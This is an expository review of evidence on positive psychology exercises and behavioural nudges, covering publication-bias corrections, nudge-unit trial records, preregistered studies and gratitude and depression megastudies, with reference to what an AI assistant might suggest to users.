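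In their re-extraction, White and colleagues left out studies that did not report enough data, which reduced Sin and Lyubomirsky's 49 wellbeing studies to 40. The online trial by Seligman and colleagues, one of the largest in the set, was excluded, and it had found a very small effect. Earlier reviewers had counted some such studies as having zero effect. Leaving them out may help explain why Bolier's average for psychological wellbeing rose from .09 to .15 before correction.

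### Other problems in the two reviews

White and colleagues also criticised how the reviewers had calculated effect sizes. Many trials measure the same people before and after an exercise, then compare the average change with how much the changes vary from person to person. The changes usually vary less than the scores themselves. If the before and after scores correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation of the changes is only 63% of the standard deviation of the scores. Applying a formula meant for two separate groups to such a test can then overstate the effect by more than half.

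Neither review described its calculations well enough for a reader to rule out this mistake. Correcting it properly requires the correlation between the before and after scores, which almost no trial reported. White and colleagues emailed a number of the researchers for it but never received it, so they relied mainly on scores from after the exercise. The mistake probably does not explain Sin and Lyubomirsky's main result, since the re-extracted average was .23, almost the same as the .24 calculated from their printed numbers.

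Comparisons between types of exercise are less reliable. To test whether individual therapy works better than self-help, for example, reviewers divide the trials into groups, but some groups in Sin and Lyubomirsky's review had only two studies, and some in Bolier's had one. White and colleagues found that 10 of 12 such tests in the first review and 15 of 16 in the second included a group with ten or fewer studies. These tests could miss even large differences, so White and colleagues declined to repeat them. These reviews give an assistant little basis for telling a user that one format works better than another.

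Both reviews also missed many trials. White and colleagues found more than 200 relevant studies with a simple database search, so they stress that their own estimates are tentative. White's earlier thesis at the University of British Columbia, *Meta-analyses of positive psychology interventions on well-being and depression* (2016), pooled all the studies from three earlier meta-analyses. After correction, the effect was r = .10 for wellbeing and .00 for depression.

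### Corrections in newer reviews

Later reviewers have found many more trials, but signs of small-study effects remain, including in the 183 trials that Wilkie and colleagues pooled. *From happiness to meaning* (Akhter, Kumar and Shaheen, 2026, *Frontiers in Psychology*), a broad review of the field, covers 15 meta-analyses. All 15 had asymmetric funnel plots, and Egger's test was significant in 11. Trim and fill reduced the average effects by 22%, with a range of 11% to 42%. For gratitude, the corrected effect was d = 0.24.

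The 22% reduction is much smaller than the two-thirds reduction that limit meta-analysis produced in Sin and Lyubomirsky's weighted average, but the methods and literatures differ. Some of the 15 meta-analyses cover topics such as flow (complete absorption in an activity) and meaning in life, where much of the evidence is observational, so the 22% is not an estimate for exercises alone.

The review also contains errors that make its exact figures hard to trust. It lists Sin and Lyubomirsky's r = .29 as d = 0.29, which halves the effect. A companion review, *Mapping the evidence base of positive psychology interventions* (Akhter, Kumar and Shaheen, 2026), repeats that mistake. It also reports lopsided funnel plots in "all five included meta-analyses", although it included 11. The direction of the finding is plausible, since it agrees with White's and Wilkie's results, but the 22% should carry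 little weight.

Some recent corrections have changed estimates very little. *A meta-analysis of the effects of mindfulness meditation training on self-reported interoception* (2025) pooled 29 studies of whether meditators become more aware of signals from their bodies and found an average effect of g = 0.31. Egger's test found no small-study effect, and a separate correction raised the estimate to 0.35. However, being more aware of one's body is not the same as having a better life, and results for mindfulness are mixed. In trials with people who had chronic pain, *The Effects of Mindfulness-Based Programs on Pain-Related Cognitions* (2026) found signs of publication bias for depression, anxiety, disability and catastrophic thoughts about pain, but none for pain intensity.

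*Meta-Analysis of Psychological and Digital Interventions to Enhance Mental Health and Well-Being*, a 2026 review of programmes for young people, also found almost no bias. Correcting for it with a version of PET-PEESE lowered the average effect by only 0.03. But the nine data points were themselves the results of meta-analyses, and comparing them would not reveal publication bias that had inflated all nine by a similar amount.

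### How far to trust the corrections

All of these methods treat a link between small samples and large effects as a sign of bias, but small trials may report larger effects because they give people more intensive help. In Sin and Lyubomirsky's set, the smallest trials include forgiveness therapy with 12 people (r = .72 in White's re-extraction), mindfulness training with 13 (.69) and life review therapy with 14 (.40). Many of the larger trials only asked people to write something down. A correction based on trial size cannot separate the benefits of intensive help from publication bias, so it may understate the effect of a good therapy.

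The objection does little to strengthen the case for the gratitude list. The three largest gratitude comparisons with usable data in that set had 132, 141 and 208 people, and their uncorrected effects were about .10, .05 and .08. If intensive help explains the large effects in small trials, then the small effects in these larger trials are what brief exercises achieve. One exception is a trial in which 90 people wrote about intensely positive experiences, which had an effect of .54.

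Researchers may also choose their sample sizes to suit the effects they expect. For example, they might recruit 30 people to test a powerful therapy but 300 to test a weak one. Kühberger, Fritz and Scherndl (2014), in *Publication Bias in Psychology*, found a correlation of −.45 between sample size and effect size in a random sample of 1,000 psychology articles, and treated it as a sign of publication bias. But *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (2019) found that larger samples went with smaller effects, though less strongly, even in preregistered studies, which should have much less bias.

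Linden and colleagues tested this explanation within 150 meta-analyses, where researchers study roughly the same question and would expect similar effects. The typical correlation between sample size and effect size was only −.16. It was the same in 57 sets of replications in which many laboratories ran the same preregistered study, which ruled out publication bias. Most of the correlation came from ignoring whether effects were positive or negative. With the signs restored, it was −.04 in the meta-analyses and −.01 in the replications. Stanley and colleagues also found little bias on average across their 200 meta-analyses.

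These surveys are good evidence that not every literature in psychology is badly inflated. They are less informative about positive psychology exercises, where the reviews by Sin and Lyubomirsky and by Wilkie both show clear small-study effects. Something other than bias could explain part of the pattern in Sin and Lyubomirsky's data, because their review mixes therapies with diary exercises, and researchers could reasonably have expected the therapies to have larger effects.

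The correction methods also often disagree, and nobody knows which one suits a given set of trials. Statisticians compare methods by simulating literatures in which they know the true effect. According to *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025), the people who invent a method often design the simulations that test it, which gives them an incentive to choose favourable conditions. Simulation studies then reach conflicting conclusions, and usually no single method performs best. White and colleagues ran trim and fill, the top-10% rule, a cumulative analysis and limit meta-analysis. They reported only the results of limit meta-analysis, on the grounds that it was the best method, so readers cannot see whether the others agreed.

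High heterogeneity makes every method less reliable. After the correction for sample size in Sin and Lyubomirsky's wellbeing data, chance still did not explain about 60% of the remaining variation between studies. The methods are even less reliable when there are few trials. In *Does Omega-3 Help After All in Autism Spectrum Disorder?* (2026), a meta-analysis from another field, PET and PEESE reversed the direction of two of five effects. Each analysis had only 6 to 12 trials, and the paper attributes the reversals to instability in the method. White's estimate of −.03 for depression is similarly no reason to think the exercises make people more depressed.

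A corrected estimate is also a prediction about a trial that nobody has run. The interval for the re-extracted wellbeing data, −.01 to .20, runs from no benefit to about d = 0.41, which is as large as the uncorrected averages in some recent reviews. Better statistics cannot narrow the interval much, because there are no large trials to anchor the estimate. Reliably detecting d = 0.10 takes about 1,600 people per group, four times as many as d = 0.20, but the largest comparison in White's wellbeing data had 237.

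## What happened to the evidence for nudges

Governments have tested nudges in trials with tens of thousands of people, a scale that positive psychology lacks. Nudge research has also had a more public dispute over publication bias, in which estimates of the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to about zero within a year. Most of these trials measure what people do, such as whether they get vaccinated or save for retirement. They can help predict whether users will follow a suggestion to write a gratitude list, but not whether writing one will help them.

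### From 0.43 to zero

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect on behaviour of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. It sorted nudges into three categories. Information nudges change what people know, for instance by comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours'. Structure nudges rearrange the options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension by default. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they already intend. Structure nudges had the largest effects, but most of an AI assistant's suggestions and reminders belong to the other two categories.

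Mertens and colleagues saw signs of publication bias and tested how much it might have inflated the average effect. The average fell to 0.31 if they assumed moderate bias and to 0.08 if they assumed severe bias. They thought the funnel plot only partly supported the severe assumption, so they kept the uncorrected figure as their main result.

In July 2022 the same journal, *PNAS*, published three letters from other researchers who had reanalysed the data. According to *How effective is nudging? #3*, the letter by Bakdash and Marusich concluded that nudges have limited rather than general effectiveness. The other two were Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. The table shows how much the results depended on the method.

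| Analysis of the same data | Average d |
|---|---|
| No correction (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.43 |
| Trim and fill (Szaszi and colleagues) | 0.08 |
| Only trials large enough to detect the effect reliably (Szaszi and colleagues) | 0.07 |
| Selection model (Szaszi and colleagues) | −0.01 |
| Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, all results (Maier and colleagues) | 0.04 |
| Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, most precise result from each study (Maier and colleagues) | 0.11 |

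### What a selection model assumes

A selection model estimates the average effect together with how trials' results affect their chances of publication. Suppose 40 published trials are significant and average d = 0.60, while another 10 are non-significant and average 0.10. The published average is 0.50. If non-significant trials are only a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones, those 10 represent 100 that researchers ran. The average across all 140 trials is then 0.24.

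Nobody observes the publication rate directly, so the analyst has to infer it from the published results. That requires an assumption about what the results would look like if nothing were missing. The usual assumption is that the true effects follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ². The results of trials with standard error SE would then follow a wider bell curve, f, with variance τ² + SE². The chance of seeing a result d in print is proportional to

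w(d/SE) × f(d),

where w is the relative chance of publication, which jumps at the threshold for significance and sometimes also at zero. The analyst finds the values of μ, τ and w that fit the published results best. If many results lie just above the threshold and few just below it, the best fit implies that non-significant trials are missing. If the published results look like the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, the best fit implies that the whole left half is missing.

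### What robust Bayesian meta-analysis adds

Maier and colleagues used robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which fits many models to the same data instead of relying on one correction for publication bias. Some models assume that the average effect is exactly zero, and others allow it to differ from zero. Some assume no publication bias, while others correct for it with a selection model or with PET or PEESE, the regressions that predict the result of an infinitely large trial. The final estimate is an average across all the models, weighted mostly by how well each one predicted the data.

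The method also gives a Bayes factor, which compares how well models with a zero average effect and models with a nonzero one predicted the data. For all nudges together it was 0.95, so both kinds of model did about equally well. The title *No evidence for nudging* is accurate in that narrow sense, but the analysis also found no evidence that the average effect was zero. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the Bayes factor was about three to one in favour of a nonzero average effect.

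The results were worse for the categories closest to what an assistant does. The data favoured an average effect of zero by 34 to 1 for information nudges and by 9 to 1 for assistance nudges, and were inconclusive for structure nudges.

### Whether the average means anything

Some nudges may work well even if the average effect is near zero. Maier and colleagues found evidence that true effects varied in every category and in every area of behaviour except finance. Szaszi and colleagues noted that if publication bias was severe, 95% of the effects would lie within 1.00 of the average of 0.08, although the bias itself could produce much of that spread. They argued that researchers should work out when nudges succeed instead of averaging their effects.

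Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the blog Data Colada, argued that the average has no meaning, corrected or not. They looked up the studies behind some of the largest and smallest effects. The largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served 50% more pasta on some days and customers ate more of it. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, told them it involved no nudge. The smallest, −0.24, came from a study of a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The researchers had expected this to reduce orders of those dishes, so it is unclear whether the effect should count as negative.

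The largest effect of a reminder in the meta-analysis came from a trial that texted teenagers about their bedtime. The texts had no significant effect on sleep across all 46 participants. The meta-analysis included only the 20 who were white, among whom the effect was significant.

Maier replied that his methods allow for effects that vary. Simmons and colleagues answered that their objection was to averaging unlike quantities, which is a separate problem from variation. The heights of a family vary, but their average is still a height. If one building is two storeys tall and another is two metres tall, the numbers don't vary, but their average of 2 is meaningless because the units differ.

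Simmons and colleagues also doubted the corrections. Maier's estimate for finance was zero with no variation, which implies that neither choosing someone's default insurance policy nor reminding them of a promise to repay a loan has any effect. They thought it more likely that the correction had failed.

Some researchers advise reading the individual studies that resemble the planned nudge. This is better than quoting an average effect, but publication bias inflates the results of small individual trials too.

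### The re-examination of September 2026

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, published in September 2026, revisited both corrections. It points out that 91% of the published effects are positive, whereas a bell curve centred near zero implies that almost half of the true effects are negative. Under the models, the discrepancy arises because researchers got many negative results and didn't publish them. But the published results would look the same if few nudges backfire, most do very little and a minority work well, so those results alone cannot show which explanation is right.

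The post then averages only the positive true effects under each model, which gives 0.44 for the selection model and 0.26 for robust Bayesian meta-analysis. These averages would be positive even if the average effect of all nudges were zero, because a bell curve centred on zero still has a positive half, and the average of that half is 0.8 times the curve's standard deviation. A developer who is about to launch a nudge doesn't know whether its effect will be positive.

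A further analysis used z-curve, a method that does not assume a bell curve, and estimated the average for positive results at 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. It also predicted that 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. Replication Index found no clear evidence that non-significant results were missing, but acknowledged that its interval was wide enough to allow for substantial selection. Settling the matter would require a set of trials with none missing.

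### Every trial from two nudge units

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained a set of trials from two "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for governments. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with US federal agencies, and the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office worked mainly with cities. Between 2015 and July 2019 the two units ran 165 trials, 87% of which had not appeared in any paper.

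DellaVigna and Linos analysed the 126 randomised trials that had a clear control group and a yes-or-no outcome, and that did not use financial incentives or changes to defaults. These trials tested 241 nudges, typically a clearer letter or a reminder email, on 23.5 million people. For comparison, they applied the same criteria to trials in academic journals, which left 26 trials of 74 nudges with about 505,000 people.

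In trials published in journals, nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points, from a base of 26.0%. In the nudge units' trials, the average was 1.4 points, from a base of 17.3%, and the median was 0.5 points.

Some of the journal results were wrong. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), another Data Colada post, found that the three largest effects came from a Swedish supermarket study of organic bananas that had not assigned its control group at random. The fourth largest came from a researcher whose university had found him guilty of falsifying data. After further checks, DellaVigna and Linos dropped the problematic studies. The academic average was then 6.4 points, still more than four times the nudge units' figure.

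The academic trials were also much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge compared with 10,006 in the nudge-unit trials. A typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 percentage points. To separate the effects of sample size and selective publication, DellaVigna and Linos fitted a model of selective publication and simulated the average effect each set of nudges would appear to have under different conditions. The table gives these averages in percentage points.

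| Nudges | Publication | With academic sample sizes | With nudge-unit sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Selective | 7.33 | 6.26 |
| Academic | Every trial | 3.81 | 3.78 |
| Nudge units | Selective | 3.35 | 2.43 |
| Nudge units | Every trial | 1.39 | 1.40 |

Small samples combined with selective publication more than double the apparent effect of the nudge units' own nudges. Small samples alone don't bias the average if every trial becomes public.

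Using the model, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that papers with no significant result were about a tenth as likely to be published as other papers. They attribute about 70% of the gap between the academic and nudge-unit averages to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, though this share is uncertain (the standard error is 26 percentage points in their main model). Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, 28% of the academic nudges were delivered in person, compared with less than 1% of those run by nudge units.

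The complete record also helps answer the question that Replication Index raised, because at least three quarters of the nudge units' estimates were positive. The best-fitting model put 78% of the trials in a group with an average effect of only 0.35 points and the rest in a group that averaged 5.09 points. So these nudges, at least, didn't have the many harmful effects that a bell curve centred on zero would imply.

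The evidence supports the critics on selective publication, however. Nine academic papers had a best result slightly above the significance threshold, and only two had one slightly below it. Individual results did not bunch above the threshold in this way. Researchers can publish a trial of five messages if one of them works, so an analysis that treats every result separately can easily miss this kind of selection.

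DellaVigna and Linos consider 1.4 points a reasonable estimate for the effect of government nudges, and a worthwhile gain given that the nudges cost almost nothing. Experts on the published literature expected far more. The median academic they surveyed predicted 4.0 points for the nudge units, while the median practitioner predicted 1.95.

### Climate nudges and repeated behaviour

Most fields have no complete record of studies, so researchers still rely on corrections for publication bias. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, applied robust Bayesian meta-analysis to 144 estimates from 91 studies. The studies tested ways of getting people to save energy, recycle or drive less without paying them. The average effect was a small improvement of d = 0.093 before correction and 0.000 after it,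 and the data favoured a zero average by 63.5 to 1.

That ratio overstates how secure the finding is, because almost all the weight in the analysis went to PET, which can over-correct. When Hardaker and colleagues left out PET and PEESE and relied on selection models, the estimate was 0.064 and the evidence was inconclusive. Only 11 of the study's estimates were for nudges in the strict sense. Their corrected average was 0.169, and the evidence was again inconclusive.

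Even without correction, the effect was 0.278 among people who had volunteered and 0.040 among those who had not. This compares different studies, so other differences between them could contribute to the gap, but it matters for an assistant that gives advice users didn't ask for.

The results of broader reviews also depend on the method used. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses, which covered incentives and training as well as nudges. The average effect was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudges with an average effect of 0.27. One correction raised it to 0.29 and another reduced it to 0.004.

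*Emotion Beyond Bias* also suggests that nudges suit one-off choices, such as picking a meal, better than behaviour people must repeat. In the synthesis, effects were clearly positive for food and the environment but not for health, although the differences between areas were not statistically reliable. However, Mehic (2026), in *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, found that environmental nudges still changed behaviour up to 60 days later, though less over time. If repetition is the difficulty, getting a user to write a gratitude list every night will be harder than getting them to write a single list.

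### What a developer could learn from its own trials

Developers cannot tell from these averages whether their own assistant's suggestions work. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) recommends relying on experiments free of publication bias, in addition to statistical corrections. Developers are well placed to run such experiments. A trial needs about 12,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.4 percentage points from a base of 17.3%, and a popular assistant could recruit that many quickly.

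A developer's record of its tests has to include the failures. The nudge units wrote down their protocols and sample-size calculations and kept every result. A developer that keeps only its successes will recreate publication bias inside the company. Suppose it tests ten useless messages on 12,000 users each and keeps only the best result. On average, that message will appear to raise uptake by about half a percentage point, which is as much as the median nudge did in the government trials.

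The measured effect also depends on what the developer counts. *Scaling Nudges*, an analysis of 123 trials, found smaller effects when researchers measured behaviour broadly, because broad measures don't count switching from one way of doing something to another as a gain. If a reminder leads users to write gratitude lists in the app instead of in a paper diary, the app's logs will show an increase even though users are writing no more lists than before. The analysis also found smaller effects among people who were unlikely to do the activity without a nudge.

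Even an accurate count of the gratitude lists users write doesn't measure their wellbeing. A government that nudges people toward vaccination already has good evidence that the vaccine works, but the evidence for gratitude lists is much weaker. If a suggestion leads an extra 1.4% of users to take up an exercise, and the exercise raises their wellbeing by d = 0.20, the average gain across everyone who received the suggestion is d = 0.0028. A trial would need about two million users per group to detect that reliably. Two separate trials would be far easier, one testing the suggestion's effect on uptake and the other testing the exercise's effect on wellbeing among users who agree to try it.

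## What preregistered trials and megastudies found

Around 2011, psychologists began to find that many well-known results did not hold up when others repeated the studies. Since then, more researchers have preregistered their trials of happiness exercises and recruited hundreds or thousands of people, so readers depend less on statistical corrections. These trials have found real improvements in mood, mostly within minutes of the exercise. The few that measured mood again weeks later found much less improvement.

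### What preregistration and large samples fix

In LAist's *The Science Of Happiness Sounds Great. But Is The Research Solid?*, Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, compares research without preregistration to throwing darts at a wall and drawing the bull's-eye afterwards. Registering a plan in advance prevents this and leaves a record of trials that are never published.

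Large samples reduce exaggeration because a small benefit can reach statistical significance without being overestimated. With 2,000 people per group, an estimated effect needs to be only about d = 0.06 to be significant.

Research on smiling shows how much these safeguards can matter. In 1988, researchers had 92 students hold a pen either in their teeth, which forces a grin, or between their lips. The grinning students found cartoons slightly funnier. Scientific American's *Here's the Happiness Research that Stands Up to Scrutiny* recounts that 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,894 people and could not reproduce the result. About two dozen laboratories then ran a preregistered experiment with nearly 4,000 people. The pen task again had no detectable effect, but people who copied someone else's smile did report better moods.

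Preregistration and large samples cannot repair a poor design. If people who write gratitude lists rate their mood 0.10 standard deviations higher merely because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find, a trial with 10,000 people will include that 0.10 in its result just as a trial with 50 would, but with a narrower confidence interval. Researchers can also preregister a weak comparison group or a final questionnaire that comes five minutes after the exercise.

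### The advice most common in the media

Dunn recalled in Science News' *Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness* that a journalist once asked her how rigorous the research behind the media's happiness advice was, and she realised she didn't know. She and her graduate student Dunigan Folk collected media stories and found that the five most common recommendations were gratitude, sociability, exercise, mindfulness or meditation, and time in nature. They then searched for experiments on how each affects mood or life satisfaction.

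According to the What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Growing a stronger evidence base for happiness* (2023), Folk and Dunn identified more than 500 studies of the five strategies, but only 57 met their criterion of being preregistered or having enough participants to detect an effect reliably. Almost 95% of the experiments on mindfulness, exercise and nature did not meet it.

Their 2024 follow-up in the *Annual Review of Psychology* covered any strategy for raising happiness but included only preregistered experiments, which left 48 papers. The table gives the verdicts from both reviews.

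| Strategy | Large or preregistered experiments (2023) | Preregistered experiments only (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | Better mood in the short term | Better mood, but unclear for how long |
| Sociability | Better mood from talking to strangers or acting extroverted, in a small set of studies | Benefits in three experiments |
| Mindfulness and meditation | Benefits in six of eight large experiments, but not in the only preregistered one | No clear benefit in two experiments |
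| Exercise | Better mood after a single session, but no evidence of a lasting gain (12 large experiments, none preregistered) | No experiments |
| Time in nature | Little evidence of a benefit | No experiments |
| Random acts of kindness | – | No clear benefit |
| Cash for people with little money | – | Higher life satisfaction |

The six favourable mindfulness experiments tested mindfulness-based stress reduction, a course that people usually take in a group. Dunn pointed out that the benefit may have come partly from being with other people. If so, an assistant that suggests meditating alone for ten minutes is leaving out part of what worked.

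Two of the gratitude experiments tested exercises that an assistant might suggest. In one, hundreds of parents wrote either a gratitude letter or an account of their week, and the letter writers reported better moods. In the other, more than 900 undergraduates either listed their daily activities or expressed gratitude by letter, text or social media. Those who expressed gratitude were happier and more satisfied with life the next day.

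Acts of kindness worked less well than their popularity suggests. In one preregistered experiment, people who were kind to others for four weeks ended up no better off than people who were kind to themselves or listed what they did each day. Spending money on other people did show a benefit when tested, so some forms of generosity may work better than others.

Sociability and cash had better support. In one of the sociability experiments, 71 adults acted bold, talkative and outgoing for a week, while another 76 acted quiet and modest. The first group reported better moods, although natural introverts gained less. But acting quiet and modest may have lowered the second group's mood, so the difference may overstate the benefit of being outgoing. The evidence for cash concerns payments from governments and organisations. An assistant can't make these payments, but it could help someone apply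 for a benefit.

Even the strategies that held up tend to have small effects. Dunn told Scientific American that if they were a diet, people might lose about four pounds.

### Objections to the filter

Some scientists thought the 2023 review was no cause for alarm. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review of happiness-increasing strategies in mentally healthy people*, Geoffrey Bird, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, said that preregistration "doesn't magically make a bad study good", and that a study can be good without it. He added that researchers have methods for combining small studies.

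Bird is right that an unregistered trial with a sensible control task can be more informative than a preregistered one with a poor control task. His confidence in pooling seems less justified, because a meta-analysis of small trials inherits any bias they share. When White and colleagues corrected Sin and Lyubomirsky's pooled average for small-study effects, it fell by two-thirds.

Peter Malinowski, a health psychologist who studies meditation, warned against discarding everything that researchers did before the standards changed. Folk and Dunn don't discard all of it. A study that fails their filter provides weak evidence that a strategy works, but it doesn't show that the strategy fails. Dunn said that people who feel better because they run three miles every morning should keep running.

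Simon Goldberg, who studies meditation at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, objected that the filter had excluded hundreds of studies, and said it was obvious that meditation training reduces symptoms of anxiety and depression. Folk and Dunn had left out meditation research on people with diagnosed mental health problems, so meditation could help those people and still do little for everyone else. An AI assistant often can't tell which group a user belongs to.

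### Gratitude exercises in 34 countries

A megastudy tests many interventions in one large trial, with the same outcomes and control groups for all of them. This makes the comparisons fairer than those between separate trials, and the interventions that fail appear in the same paper as those that succeed. In *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being*, Nicholas Coles and 35 colleagues assigned 10,696 people in 34 countries to one of six gratitude practices or one of three control tasks. Jones (2026), in *Mega-study analyzes the impact of gratitude interventions*, describes the six practices:

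- writing and sending a message to someone they were grateful to
- writing a letter to such a person without sending it
- listing five things they were grateful for
- writing down five things from the previous day and imagining life without them
- Naikan reflection, a Japanese practice in which people consider what they have received, what they have given and how they could help more
- writing a letter of thanks to God or another higher power.

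People in the control groups wrote about a past event, wrote about recent interesting events, or only filled in the questionnaire. None of them listed hassles, a control task that may have made gratitude exercises look more effective than they were in some early trials.

| Outcome | Effect of gratitude practices (d) |
|---|---|
| Positive mood | 0.37 |
| Optimism | 0.24 |
| Negative mood | −0.22 |
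| Envy | −0.16 |
| Indebtedness | 0.15 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.12 |

The average person who did a gratitude practice scored at about the 64th percentile of the control group for positive mood, but only the 55th for life satisfaction. The practices also made people feel more indebted. Coles and colleagues count this among the improvements that theories of gratitude predict, because feeling indebted encourages people to return favours, but not everyone will enjoy the feeling.

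In the study by Coles and colleagues, the average effect across positive mood, negative mood and life satisfaction is 0.24. That is close to the 0.26 that White and colleagues got by correcting Bolier's data for small-study effects, and a little above the 0.19 in Choi's gratitude meta-analysis. But most of the trials in those reviews measured people after days or weeks of practice, while Coles and colleagues measured them immediately after a single exercise.

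The effects varied between countries, with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.19 depending on the outcome. Even with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect on life satisfaction would range from about −0.08 to 0.32 across 95% of countries. Coles and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses these practices in a randomly chosen country can expect them to improve positive mood, but not the other outcomes. An assistant that gives the same suggestion everywhere would therefore rely on an average that doesn't apply to many of its users.

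Jones reports that the practices had a large impact in Mexico, almost none in Norway and little in Japan. Figures for individual countries are imprecise, because the average country had only about 315 participants. If they were spread evenly over the nine tasks, the standard error of that country's effect would be about 0.12. The megastudy also linked the size of the effects to religiosity and other cultural differences, but only in an exploratory analysis.

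The choice of practice mattered less. Sending a message had the largest effect, and listing five things, the most popular of the six exercises, had the smallest. Paulo Sérgio Boggio, a Brazilian co-author, attributes this to social connection. The standard deviation between practices was at most 0.08 for any outcome, which implies that the best and worst of the six typically differed by no more than about 0.2. The gratitude list is still a reasonable suggestion, but a message to a friend looks slightly better and takes no longer.

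Four members of the team had already run a smaller comparison. In *The efficacy of seven gratitude interventions for promoting subjective well-being*, Dang, Coles and colleagues (2025) first ran a study, which was not preregistered, testing five exercises on 1,155 American online workers. They then ran a preregistered experiment with 1,579 people that added a list and a letter addressed to God. Half of the participants in the second study spent less than two and a half minutes on their task before going straight to the questionnaires.

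Results were less consistent for life satisfaction than for emotions, which may partly reflect sample size. Dang and colleagues planned for about 143 people per task, enough to detect an effect of 0.40. If the true effect was 0.20, a comparison between one exercise and one control task had only about a 40% chance of detecting it.

The exercises that made people feel most grateful also improved their mood the most, as one would expect if gratitude itself produces the benefit. But participants who want to please the researchers might raise their ratings of both gratitude and mood, and exercises with a more obvious purpose would then score higher on both.

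### Twelve ten-minute programmes for depression

The best evidence on what a single short exercise does weeks later comes from *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* (2026). Its organisers invited anyone aged 13 or over to submit an online programme that took no more than ten minutes. Fifty teams, including researchers, students and popular YouTubers, submitted 66 programmes. The organisers chose 11 and added an established programme based on behavioural activation, a treatment in which people plan positive activities.

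The researchers preregistered the trial, which enrolled 7,505 US adults with at least moderate symptoms on a standard depression questionnaire. The control group spent ten minutes learning about trout. Everyone was asked to complete a follow-up survey four weeks later, and 78% did.

Immediately afterwards, 11 of the 12 programmes had increased agency (people's belief that they could find ways around their problems), with effects from 0.12 to 0.37. Eleven made people more confident that their depression could change, 11 made them more ready to work on it, and nine reduced hopelessness. All of these results stayed significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The depression questionnaire covers the past two weeks, so it could show a benefit only at the follow-up.

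By then, two of the 12 programmes had reduced depression more than the control, a lesson about trout. One taught people to reframe a negative thought (d = 0.15), and the other used videos to teach them to manage their attention (d = 0.14). Neither effect was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so none of the 12 still clearly beat the control.

The average effect of all 12 programmes on depression was 0.07, which was just significant. If every programme had that same effect, chance would typically produce a highest estimate of about 0.15 and a lowest of about −0.01, which match the highest and lowest in the trial. The results therefore give little reason to prefer the two leading programmes, and they are compatible with a very small benefit from all 12. The trial could reliably detect a single programme's effect only if it was about 0.16 or more.

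The people who learned about trout also improved substantially, with depression scores falling by 3.0 points on a 27-point scale (d = 0.58). People could join only if their score was high that day, so many probably joined at a bad time and then recovered. The best programme lowered scores by a further 0.76 points. Without a control group, researchers would have credited that programme with the full 3.75 points, about five times its apparent effect.

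In one programme, users described a negative thought that troubled them, and a language model wrote a story in which someone overcame it. The effect on agency was 0.20 right after users read the story. Four weeks later, the effects were 0.01 for agency and 0.05 for depression, and neither was significant. Because the programme produced a story rather than a conversation, the result is weak evidence about the effects of a long conversation with a current assistant.

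Two other programmes come closer to what assistants do in ordinary use. One taught people to savour good memories, the present moment and future events, much as a gratitude exercise does. Its effect on depression after four weeks was 0.02. The other asked people which symptom they most wanted to improve, then recommended an app, a therapist or some other support to match their preferences. It was the only programme with no significant immediate effect on any outcome, and four weeks later its users were less ready to make changes than the control group (d = −0.14). Til Wykes of King's College London had suggested, in response to Folk and Dunn's review, that matching people to strategies might help, since people differ.

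At four weeks, readiness to change across all 12 programmes was also slightly lower than in the control group. Perhaps people in the programmes had hoped for an improvement that never came. Or the control group may have been readier because they had signed up to test a mental health resource and had so far received only facts about trout. The team wrote the two-question scale for this study, and answers to the two questions were only weakly correlated. The finding is a reason to check for harm in future trials, but not strong evidence of it.

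### How much of the effect lasts

Among these large trials, only the depression megastudy shows effects on the same outcomes fading. The table gives the average effect of the 12 programmes, with positive numbers for improvements.

| Outcome | Right after the programme (d) | Four weeks later (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Belief that depression can change | 0.21 | 0.04, not significant |
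| Readiness to change | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Hopelessness | 0.12 | 0.01, not significant |
| Depression | – | 0.07 |

More than half of the gain in agency and almost all of the gain in hope disappeared within a month. Immediate results did not consistently predict which programme would help most later. The programme that raised agency most on the day had the largest effect on depression four weeks later, but the one that reduced hopelessness most on the day had the smallest.

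Elsewhere, researchers mostly stopped measuring early. They measured effects within minutes of the exercise in the 34-country gratitude trial and in Dang's experiments, and the next day among the 900 undergraduates. The extroversion experiment covered the week in which people were acting extroverted. For physical exercise, Folk and Dunn found good evidence only that mood improves after a single session. The kindness experiment ran for four weeks and found no benefit.

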